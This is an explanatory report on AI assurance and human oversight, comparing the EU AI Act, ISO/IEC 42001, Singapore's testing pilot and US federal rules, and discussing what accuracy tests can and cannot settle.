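# Human oversight in AI assurance and the balance between technical expertise and ethical review

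## What is AI assurance, and where do people come into it?

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy. Measuring means gathering data on how the system behaves, such as its error rate, and documents on how its makers designed it. Evaluating means comparing those findings with a benchmark and weighing the risks. Communicating means reporting the results to people who have decisions to make, such as a regulator or a hospital board choosing software. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an accountant examines a company's figures, or the controls behind them, and gives an opinion that investors and lenders can rely on. AI assurance techniques range from mathematical proof that a program meets its specification to structured discussion of the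 harm a system might do, and most assessments need several.

People have two roles in AI assurance. Overseers watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. Assurers carry out the assessment and decide what to conclude from the evidence.

### What an engagement produces

Accountants have a settled definition of an assurance engagement. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject suitable for examination, criteria that provide a frame of reference for judging it, enough relevant evidence, and a written report. The three parties are the practitioner who gives the conclusion, whoever is responsible for the subject, and the people who will rely on the result.

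Assuring an AI system involves a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and a judgement on whether the evidence is sufficient. Nobody can check a claim such as "This recruitment tool does not disadvantage women" until someone decides what counts as a disadvantage, which figures to compare, and how large a gap is tolerable. Agreed technical standards can settle some of those questions in advance, and the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

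*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of a full assurance engagement, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built and tried on two working organisations. The assurer first identifies the people in each role: the leaders who wanted the system, its designers and developers, those who put it into service, its users, and the people it affects. The assurer interviews them about every stage, from the original business case to monitoring after launch, and collects data, source code, models and documentation. Using a rubric called a maturity matrix, the assurer then rates each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process the team followed and once for its results.

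The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assurer did not get enough access to evaluate the system, for instance because the firm withheld data, so it does not indicate whether the system is good or bad. The second means the assurer had adequate access and found that the system falls short of the industry's baseline expectations. The third means the system meets the baseline but there is no evidence of best practice, and the highest means it meets best practice too.

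One pilot covered a tool that labelled business documents in a large private firm, and the other covered a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. Eleven interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would probably have missed. The document tool was built largely because management wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, and one of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people later in the process but had no way to find out. These findings all concern process. The researchers did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so the pilots provide little evidence of how well the other half of the rubric works.

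### Who does the assessing, and on whom

A firm can carry out assurance on its own systems or bring in a third party, meaning a body independent of the firms that build and use the system. The firm's own staff know the business and can see everything, but they have a stake in the result, while a third party has less of a stake but often much less access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find the same problem among developers of the most capable general-purpose models, where company statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, and independent assessors frequently cannot see enough to judge the risk.

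A company can assure its own AI systems without having developers check their own work. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) holds that auditors, whether internal or external, need operational independence from those they audit, so a separate audit department can qualify but the product team cannot. Firms may not accept external assurance, however. One company lawyer interviewed by Kim and colleagues could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. The lawyer's reason was that internal teams know both the business and the system better.

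The firm under assessment may be a provider or a deployer. Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A company that sells software for reading medical scans is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. A firm that builds a system for its own use is both. Evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other. The provider can test its software on thousands of archived scans, but those tests may not show how well it works with the hospital's scanners, patients and staffing. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too.

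### Assurance and audit

The literature has no agreed distinction between "assurance" and "audit", and two of the most detailed recent proposals use the words in nearly opposite ways.

| Source | Audit | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | One group of techniques among several, such as a bias audit or a compliance audit | The whole work of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness |
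| Kim and colleagues | A check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong | A check on process and outcomes throughout a system's life, to improve it; includes audit |
| Mökander | Any structured check of a system or organisation against a predefined baseline, by insiders or outsiders | No separate definition; consultancies sell audits under this name |
| Brundage and colleagues | A rigorous third-party examination with deep access to non-public information | The confidence that an audit yields, on a scale of four levels |

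Part of the disagreement is about tone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers already call much of this work "audit", but they prefer "assurance" because it sounds constructive and voluntary, while "audit" sounds punitive. For Brundage and colleagues, an audit includes both verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it.

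A "frontier AI audit" and a "third-party assurance engagement" can be much the same kind of activity, although the first covers a whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally, and the second covers a single system. The UK government's usage is the easiest to translate other terms into, because it treats assurance as the general term and audit as one way of doing it. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) likewise treats auditing as one specialism within a wider assurance profession. Whichever terms are used, a buyer can learn little from a vendor's statement that its product has passed an audit without knowing who did the work and what they checked the product against.

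### Three questions about the same system

Technical testing checks whether a system works by measuring its accuracy, error rates, robustness and security. Legal review checks whether the system and its use comply with the law, such as data protection law, discrimination law, or the rules for a particular sector like medical devices. Ethical review considers whether the use is acceptable, fair and proportionate, even if the system works and the law allows it. Mökander separates the three by their baselines, which are technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles.

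He also borrows the engineering distinction between building the system right and building the right system. A woman with a strong CV could not find work because a vetting program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file. This was a failure to build the system right, since a correct match would have benefited the applicant, the employer and the firm holding the data, and better engineering could in principle have produced one.

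Clearview AI is a case of the second kind. The company sells facial recognition to police and other government agencies, and it built its training data by copying billions of pictures from social media without asking the people in them. In 2021 it submitted its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal body that tests such products. Clearview ranked in the top 10 of nearly 100 vendors at finding the right face in a large collection of photographs, according to Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021). In the institute's other test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, the algorithm was over 99 per cent accurate across demographic groups for images such as visa photographs and mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image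 struggle*.

None of this answered the objection, which was about where the pictures came from and what the tool was for. Higher accuracy arguably makes that objection stronger, since a better matcher identifies more people who never agreed to it. Clearview faced a public backlash and lawsuits, and a settlement barred it from selling its technology to private companies in the United States. Mökander wrote in 2023 that it was still unclear whether the company had broken the law, but that it had evidently violated what people expected of it. The tool clearly met the technical standard, but its legality was disputed and many people considered it unethical.

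In most cases, the three approaches overlap. A lawyer who wants to know whether a hiring tool discriminates will usually need someone to measure its outputs, and an unreliable system is hard to defend on ethical grounds, however good its purpose. Mökander therefore treats the approaches as a continuum. They still require different skills, and a good answer to one question does not settle the others.

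### Overseers and assurers

"Human oversight" most often means the work of overseers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers in fields that include psychology, computer science and law, defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation assigns people to the role and trains them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. Overseers monitor the system and its outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, they are effective if they make harms fewer and less severe.

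The least demanding of those results is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to spot a bad output that may look like a good one. The most demanding result is what the authors call synergy, in which the overseer overrides the system when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

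An overseer's work is therefore part of what an assurer examines. Suppose a hospital says that its scan-reading software is safe because a radiologist checks every output. That claim needs evidence about the radiologist's checking as much as about the software's accuracy, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

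Assurers use a different kind of judgement. They choose which claims to examine and which criteria to apply, and they decide when they have seen enough evidence. Even with a detailed rubric, they have to adapt the questions to each organisation. Some of the experts Kim and colleagues consulted expected errors from gaps in assurers' skills and from professionals judging the same thing differently. An assurer who is incompetent or has an interest in the outcome can give a bad system a favourable report. This concerns the UK government, which values the domestic assurance market at over £1 billion and finds the quality of what is sold there unclear.

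Much confusion comes from using one phrase for both groups. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, includes both meanings in a single chapter on evaluation and oversight. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, spoke about users who need training to know when to override an AI recommendation. Daniel Ho of Stanford University called for external oversight by auditors who can themselves be audited. Both are reasonable, but having one does not provide the other. For example, a hospital may have diligent radiologists but no outside assessment of its software, and a certified product may run without anyone monitoring it.

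### Three layers of oversight, in one hospital

Some of the people who oversee an AI system work away from where it is used. Gaube and colleagues separate the task from the oversight of it, using head scans as an example. In the task layer, an AI tool analyses a CT scan for bleeding in the brain, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan with that help and decides what to do. The risks are a missed bleed, a delayed diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. The oversight around this task has at least three layers.

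In real-time oversight, the radiologist compares the tool's flag with the current patient's image, history and any earlier scans, and can ignore the flag, correct the draft report or ask for a second opinion. The radiologist is both user and overseer here, because the framework describes roles, not individuals. Time pressure and frequent false alarms are the main threats to this oversight.

Systemic oversight means checking the system's performance across many patients. Senior radiologists, safety teams and the system's designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and changes after a software update, perhaps weekly or monthly. They can find problems that no single scan would reveal, such as poorer performance in one group of patients or a slow decline as scanning practice changes. They can have the model retrained, limit its use to certain patients, or suspend it. But they depend on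 records, so they will miss a pattern of overrides if radiologists don't log them, and averages can hide clinically important errors.

Compliance oversight enforces regulations, professional standards and contracts. In the hospital example, compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies are responsible for it and can demand retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification. The paper's general definition describes this layer as monitoring in real time, but its worked example relies on periodic audits and reports of serious incidents, which seems closer to how such bodies operate.

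The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same false alarm can override it each time but cannot retrain the model, so they have to report the problem to someone higher up who can. Writing the arrangement down can show where it would fail. When the authors applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They have tried the template on four such cases, which suggests it helps people think through a design but does not yet show that it reduces harm.

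The compliance layer also combines the two senses of oversight. An accreditation body that inspects the hospital's use of the tool is an overseer in this framework because it monitors and can intervene. It also does an assurer's work, since it asks for evidence to support the claim that the tool is safe in use, including evidence about the radiologists and the safety team, and judges whether that evidence is enough.

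## How do current schemes divide testing, oversight and ethical review?

The EU AI Act divides assurance work between the firm that builds an AI system and the organisation that uses it. A tool that sorts CVs, for example, needs measurement and some judgement about fairness. If a software company sells such a tool to a supermarket chain and a city council, the company is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

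The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act so that they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The original deadline for hiring tools was six days later.

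### Does the tool count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. A provider can classify its system as not high-risk if the system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, and register the system in an EU database. But the exception never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their work history will normally count as high-risk.

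Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a hiring tool probably doesn't escape high-risk status just because a person makes the final decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) says such a tool may still be high-risk if it materially influences that decision. Another law firm briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the draft's high-risk examples. It adds that the draft covers the hiring of freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

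Some uses never reach this stage because the Act bans them. For example, an employer may not use emotion recognition on its staff, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did. Legislators made the ethical judgement in advance, so a good test result cannot make these uses legal.

### What the provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider must ensure that its product meets them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the amended wording.

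Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system exists. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a CV tool might mark down people who took a career break to raise children, or recruiters might use it to rank existing staff for promotion, which it was not designed to do. The provider should remove such risks through design where it can, reduce those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

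The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act gives no figures for these and no limit on the risk that may remain after all precautions. Article 9 requires only that this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement because it runs the process. What looks like an engineering requirement therefore includes an ethical decision. An engineer can measure how often the tool wrongly rejects older applicants, but the provider must still decide what rate is acceptable.

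Article 10 requires training and testing datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to take account of the setting in which deployers will use the system. The provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and correct them. To do so, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act lets a provider process such data for bias checks when this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do. The provider must secure the data, not share it, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

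Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that shows how the system complies, and Article 12 requires it to build in automatic logs. Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could make it unreliable or harmful, and the oversight measures it needs. The instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people, but only "when appropriate".

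Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but does not define that level.

European standards are supposed to fill in much of the missing detail. The European Commission has ordered them for ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. If the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short. In spring 2026 the Commission expected the first standards later that year, with its own review to follow. The standards were late, and difficulties over them helped drive the postponement to 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even when they arrive, they seem unlikely to settle every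 threshold for every use.

### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Article 43 contains several routes. A CV tool goes through the lightest, internal control, in which no outsider examines the tool before it goes on sale. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and attaches the CE marking.

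The same route applies to every use in Annex III except biometrics, so it also covers software that scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Regulators in each country, called market surveillance authorities, can still intervene once a product is on the market, and the provider must keep its documentation available to them for ten years.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside check. A provider can choose to assess the system itself, a procedure called internal control, only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. If these do not exist, or if the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. According to the Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the provider's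 quality management system and technical documentation. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. The maker of a medical device with an AI component goes through the medical device assessment, which also covers the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendment clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

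The Act relies on self-assessment for hiring tools, even though a discriminatory tool can do serious harm, probably partly because few assessors are available. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to hiring and the other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What the employer must do

Article 26 applies to both the supermarket and the council. Each employer must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and monitor how the tool performs. If it has reason to think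 that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and alert the authorities and the provider or distributor.

As a public body, the council must also register its use of the tool in the EU database, and it must not use the tool if the provider has not registered the tool there.

Article 26 does not define competence. It sets no minimum training hours, no limit on how many applications one person may review, and no required error-detection rate. An employer can also organise its staff as it likes when implementing the provider's oversight measures. That flexibility makes sense, because a council with ten vacancies and a supermarket with thousands need different arrangements. But it also means an overseer can look adequate on paper without anyone having measured whether they notice mistakes.

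The amendment weakened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 did not change. An employer that runs a general course on AI might therefore satisfy Article 4 but still breach Article 26 because its recruiters have no authority to overrule the tool.

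### Who has to assess the effect on people's rights

Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to requiring an ethical review of a particular use. It requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The council must do one for its CV tool because it is a public body, but the supermarket does not have to because the article does not cover private employers.

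Besides public bodies, the duty covers private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may count as providing public services. The duty depends on what the deployer is rather than on whom the tool affects, so applicants assessed by the same software could have different protection. A private hospital that uses the CV tool to hire nurses seems to fall under the duty, while a supermarket that uses the same tool does not.

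The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific harms that they might suffer, given what the provider has disclosed
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints

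Most of these are descriptions. Article 27 does not oblige the council to consult applicants, compare the tool with other ways of hiring, or conclude that the use is proportionate. The council sends its results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, but does not have to wait for approval. It may also rely on an assessment from a similar earlier case, or on one the provider has already carried out. That saves effort, but could undermine the purpose of having the deployer look at its own circumstances.

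The supermarket may still have to assess the tool's effect on privacy and other rights under data protection law, and the Act obliges it to use the provider's instructions in that assessment. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* interprets Article 27 as a minimum that member states' authorities may exceed, but interprets the provider's duties as fully harmonised because their main purpose is to let AI products circulate freely across the EU. The Act also allows countries to adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers.

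### What can be lost between provider and deployer

The division has a sensible basis. Most technical duties fall on the provider because it has the code, the training data and the engineers. Much of the judgement about context falls to the deployer because it knows its applicants, vacancies and staff. But some important facts only emerge when somebody combines what the provider and the deployer know, and the Act does not always require anyone to do that.

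Bias may appear only after the provider has tested the tool. The provider tests it on data that should represent typical applicants, and reports its accuracy. The supermarket then sets the tool to pass only the top 5 per cent of candidates, a much stricter cut-off than the provider tested. At that setting the tool might reject nearly everyone over fifty. Article 26 requires the supermarket to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions, but not to measure the results for different groups. The amendment's preamble acknowledges that harmful bias can result from what deployers do. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data to look for such bias, but states that they are not obliged to.

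Article 9 also leaves a gap, because it requires the provider to manage only the risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This doesn't cover the risk that a human resources department is too busy to read rejected CVs. That problem should appear in the council's rights impact assessment, but at the supermarket it may not appear in any document.

Oversight can fail in the same place. Suppose the instructions require a trained recruiter to review every rejection, and the supermarket has two recruiters for 50,000 applications a month. The provider has identified a suitable measure and the supermarket has assigned qualified people, so each can produce evidence that it did its part. Yet the recruiters would have less than half a minute for each review, even if they did nothing else. The supermarket arguably breaches its duty to support its overseers,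 but a regulator would have to examine the workload to find out.

The roles can also change without the employer noticing. Suppose the council drops the specialist tool and has its staff rank CVs with a general-purpose chatbot. This changes the chatbot's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so under Article 25 the council becomes the provider, with all the duties of Articles 9 to 15. Normally the original provider must help by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. The amendment sets out this help in more detail and adds fines for withholding it. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The council would then have to show that the chatbot meets the Act's requirements without the information it needs to do so.

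Supervision is also split between European and national authorities. If one company makes both the CV tool and the general-purpose model beneath it, the amended Act makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising that company. A national authority still supervises the supermarket. If that authority finds a problem that seems to start in the software, it can make a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

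### What the 2026 amendment left alone

The amendment runs to almost a hundred pages but barely changes this division of labour. It does not change the articles on risk management, logs, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. It also leaves in place the deployer's duties in Article 26, the rules on who must assess the effect on rights and what the assessment contains, and the provider's right to assess its own hiring tool.

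The changes mostly reduce paperwork. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A deployer that has done a data protection impact assessment can refer to it or copy parts of it into its rights assessment. The AI Office will also provide a questionnaire. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers do not have to repeat work.

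The new dates probably matter more than any of this. The rules apply to a system put on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV tool that the supermarket bought in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

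ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard, published in December 2023, for how organisations manage AI. The organisation sets its own policy and objectives, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and audits itself. A certification body can then examine those arrangements and issue a certificate, usually for three years with yearly checks.

The certificate applies to the management system. It does not mean that the auditor tested the CV tool or found its error rate tolerable, because the standard sets no performance level for any product. A well-run company can still make a biased tool, although good management should help it discover the bias.

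Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act either. The Act requires providers to have a quality management system, but the European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match that requirement, and ordered a separate European standard aimed at compliance with the Act. The Act requires no outside check of a CV tool before sale, and the outside audit for the voluntary certificate examines the company rather than the product.

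### Singapore paired testers with deployers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the authority set up, took a more practical approach. Their Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025 and reported that May, matched 17 organisations using generative AI in real applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested each whole application in its working context rather than the underlying model alone.

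This arrangement addresses the gap left by the EU's division by pairing someone who knows how to test with someone who knows how the system will be used. The pairs found that deciding what to test took much of the effort, because the risks that mattered depended on the application. Few pairs had suitable test data, so they had to create realistic and difficult cases, sometimes with AI. Checking only the final output was often not enough, and testers learned more by examining the intermediate steps.

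Human experts were necessary throughout. Grading every answer by hand would have been too slow, so testers often used a language model as the judge. But experts still had to design the grading instructions and compare the model's marks with their own before anyone could rely on its grading.

The pilot was voluntary and produced lessons but issued no certificates. Its participants were willing to let outsiders examine their systems, so it provides little evidence about organisations that are reluctant to do so. It also did not track whether the tested applications later caused less harm. In July 2025 the organisers turned it into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and extended it to AI agents.

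### US agencies answer for their own use

The American federal rules apply to the government's own use of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

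Agencies often buy their AI from vendors, which would make them deployers in EU terms, but the memorandum gives them testing duties that the EU places on providers. They must test a system before use, in a way that reflects the real task. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency has to test the system by submitting queries and studying the answers. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, provide for human intervention, offer affected people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

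The agency also writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Article 27 of the EU Act requires neither an independent reviewer nor a decision to accept the risk.

The weakness is that everyone involved works for the agency. Its chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical operations, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the Office of Management and Budget.

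### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who tests | Who oversees the system in use | Who judges acceptability | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, CV-sorting tool | The provider | Staff whom the deployer assigns | The provider, for residual risk; legislators, for banned uses; some deployers must also assess effects on rights | Not before sale; authorities can investigate later |
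| EU AI Act, biometric system without harmonised standards | The provider | Staff whom the deployer assigns | As for the CV tool | Yes, usually a notified body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, by methods it chooses | Staff whom the organisation assigns | The organisation's management | Yes, but the certification body examines the management system only |
| Singapore's pilot | A specialist firm, together with the deployer | The deployer; the pilot set no rules for this | The deployer, with the tester's advice | Yes, by agreement with the deployer |
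| US federal rules (M-25-21) | The agency | Trained agency staff | The agency official who accepts the risk | No; the reviewer works for the agency but did not develop the system |

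## What can technical tests settle, and what do they leave to judgement?

A technical test, whoever runs it, can show how often a system gives the expected answer on a particular set of cases. But somebody has to decide before the test what to count, which answers are correct, and whose cases to include, and afterwards whether the score is good enough.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that was advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could get a similar score by telling everyone they don't have it.

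Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Recall and precision separate the two errors. Recall is the share of melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Raising one often lowers the other, so developers have to decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are worth one earlier diagnosis. They can also merge the two measures into a single score, but then an outsider will struggle to see how they weighted each one.

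Even a simple error rate depends on what the evaluator divides by. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the system's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so about one in 200 was wrong. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent, which only makes sense as a share of all the faces scanned. The first figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone, and the second to a person deciding whether to walk past the camera.

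An average can also hide large differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory, a UK measurement institute, tested the software that police use to compare a suspect's picture with millions of custody photographs. *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. At certain settings, the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Separate results for each sex and each ethnic group can miss a problem that mainly affects one combination of the two. Testing every combination takes far more data, so the evaluator has to choose which ones matter.

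### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and education researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They judge a measurement by its reliability and validity. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply both ideas to computer systems.

A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, including when someone repeats it later. Universal Credit, a UK benefits system, measured income unreliably. It added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Its developers might have found the problem by moving the start of the window and checking whether the result changed.

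A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. COMPAS, a program used in American courts, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. Police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. A program could therefore predict arrests very well and still predict reoffending poorly.

The same problem affected software that selected American patients for extra medical support. It used the predicted cost of their care to estimate how much care they needed. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because their access to care differed. In one such model, only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black. Better cost predictions would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

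Validity also depends on how people use a score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill with AI, treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used rather than of the test itself. The melanoma app's results might be good evidence for using the app to decide who sees a specialist first, but poor evidence for using it instead of a specialist. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it, so an assurer cannot treat it as a yes-or-no check.

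### Eight setups with the same accuracy

Yorke (2026) examined how much a single accuracy figure can hide in *Beyond accuracy*. She gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008, and had it assign each to one of 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, and Yorke counted the model's label as correct if it matched theirs.

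She compared eight setups that a public body might reasonably choose. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a rule for applying them and six worked examples. Other setups left out the examples, asked the model to reason before answering, or told it the historical period. Accuracy ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. For 17.9 per cent, some setups agreed with the human coders and others did not. When Yorke ran the default five times with identical settings, 5.4 per cent of questions still changed label at least once. Pairs of those runs disagreed on an average of 2.8 per cent of labels.

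Several models can be about equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. One model might reject a job applicant whom another would accept, even though the provider could just as well have chosen either. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) suggest that providers train several comparable models and measure how much they disagree about each person. Deployers could then have someone look more closely at the disputed cases. They argue that this would help providers comply with the AI Act, which requires them to document accuracy for "specific persons" as well as groups. No court has yet tested this interpretation of the Act.

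Agreement between models does not show that they are right, however. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups agreed on a label for 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. These account for just over half of the default setup's disagreements with the coders, and comparing setups would not have revealed any of them. All eight used the same underlying model, so their shared mistakes are not surprising.

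Some of the 191 may not be mistakes. One MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners, and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the setups labelled this Law and Crime, while the other three setups labelled it Social Welfare. Either label seems reasonable, but only one counts as correct.

Yorke then showed how an evaluator could raise the score without improving the system. She kept only the 908 questions on which all eight setups agreed. The default's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no label had changed. The exclusions also altered the mix of topics by removing half of the questions about public lands. Anyone who sees only the higher figure would need to know which questions the evaluator left out.

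She also simulated a common safeguard, in which a person reviews the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, by flagging any output that scored below 0.99. Under the default setup, this rule flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs, and 83.6 per cent of the rest were accurate. When the model had to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9 per cent, and the rest were barely more accurate than the full set. The highest share flagged in any of the eight setups was 41.0 per cent.

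Part of that gap may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When a model reasons first, her procedure may read its confidence before it has settled on an answer. But a public body could make the same mistake and still truthfully report that a person reviews uncertain cases. Yorke did not study the reviewers, so the experiment does not show how many errors they would have caught.

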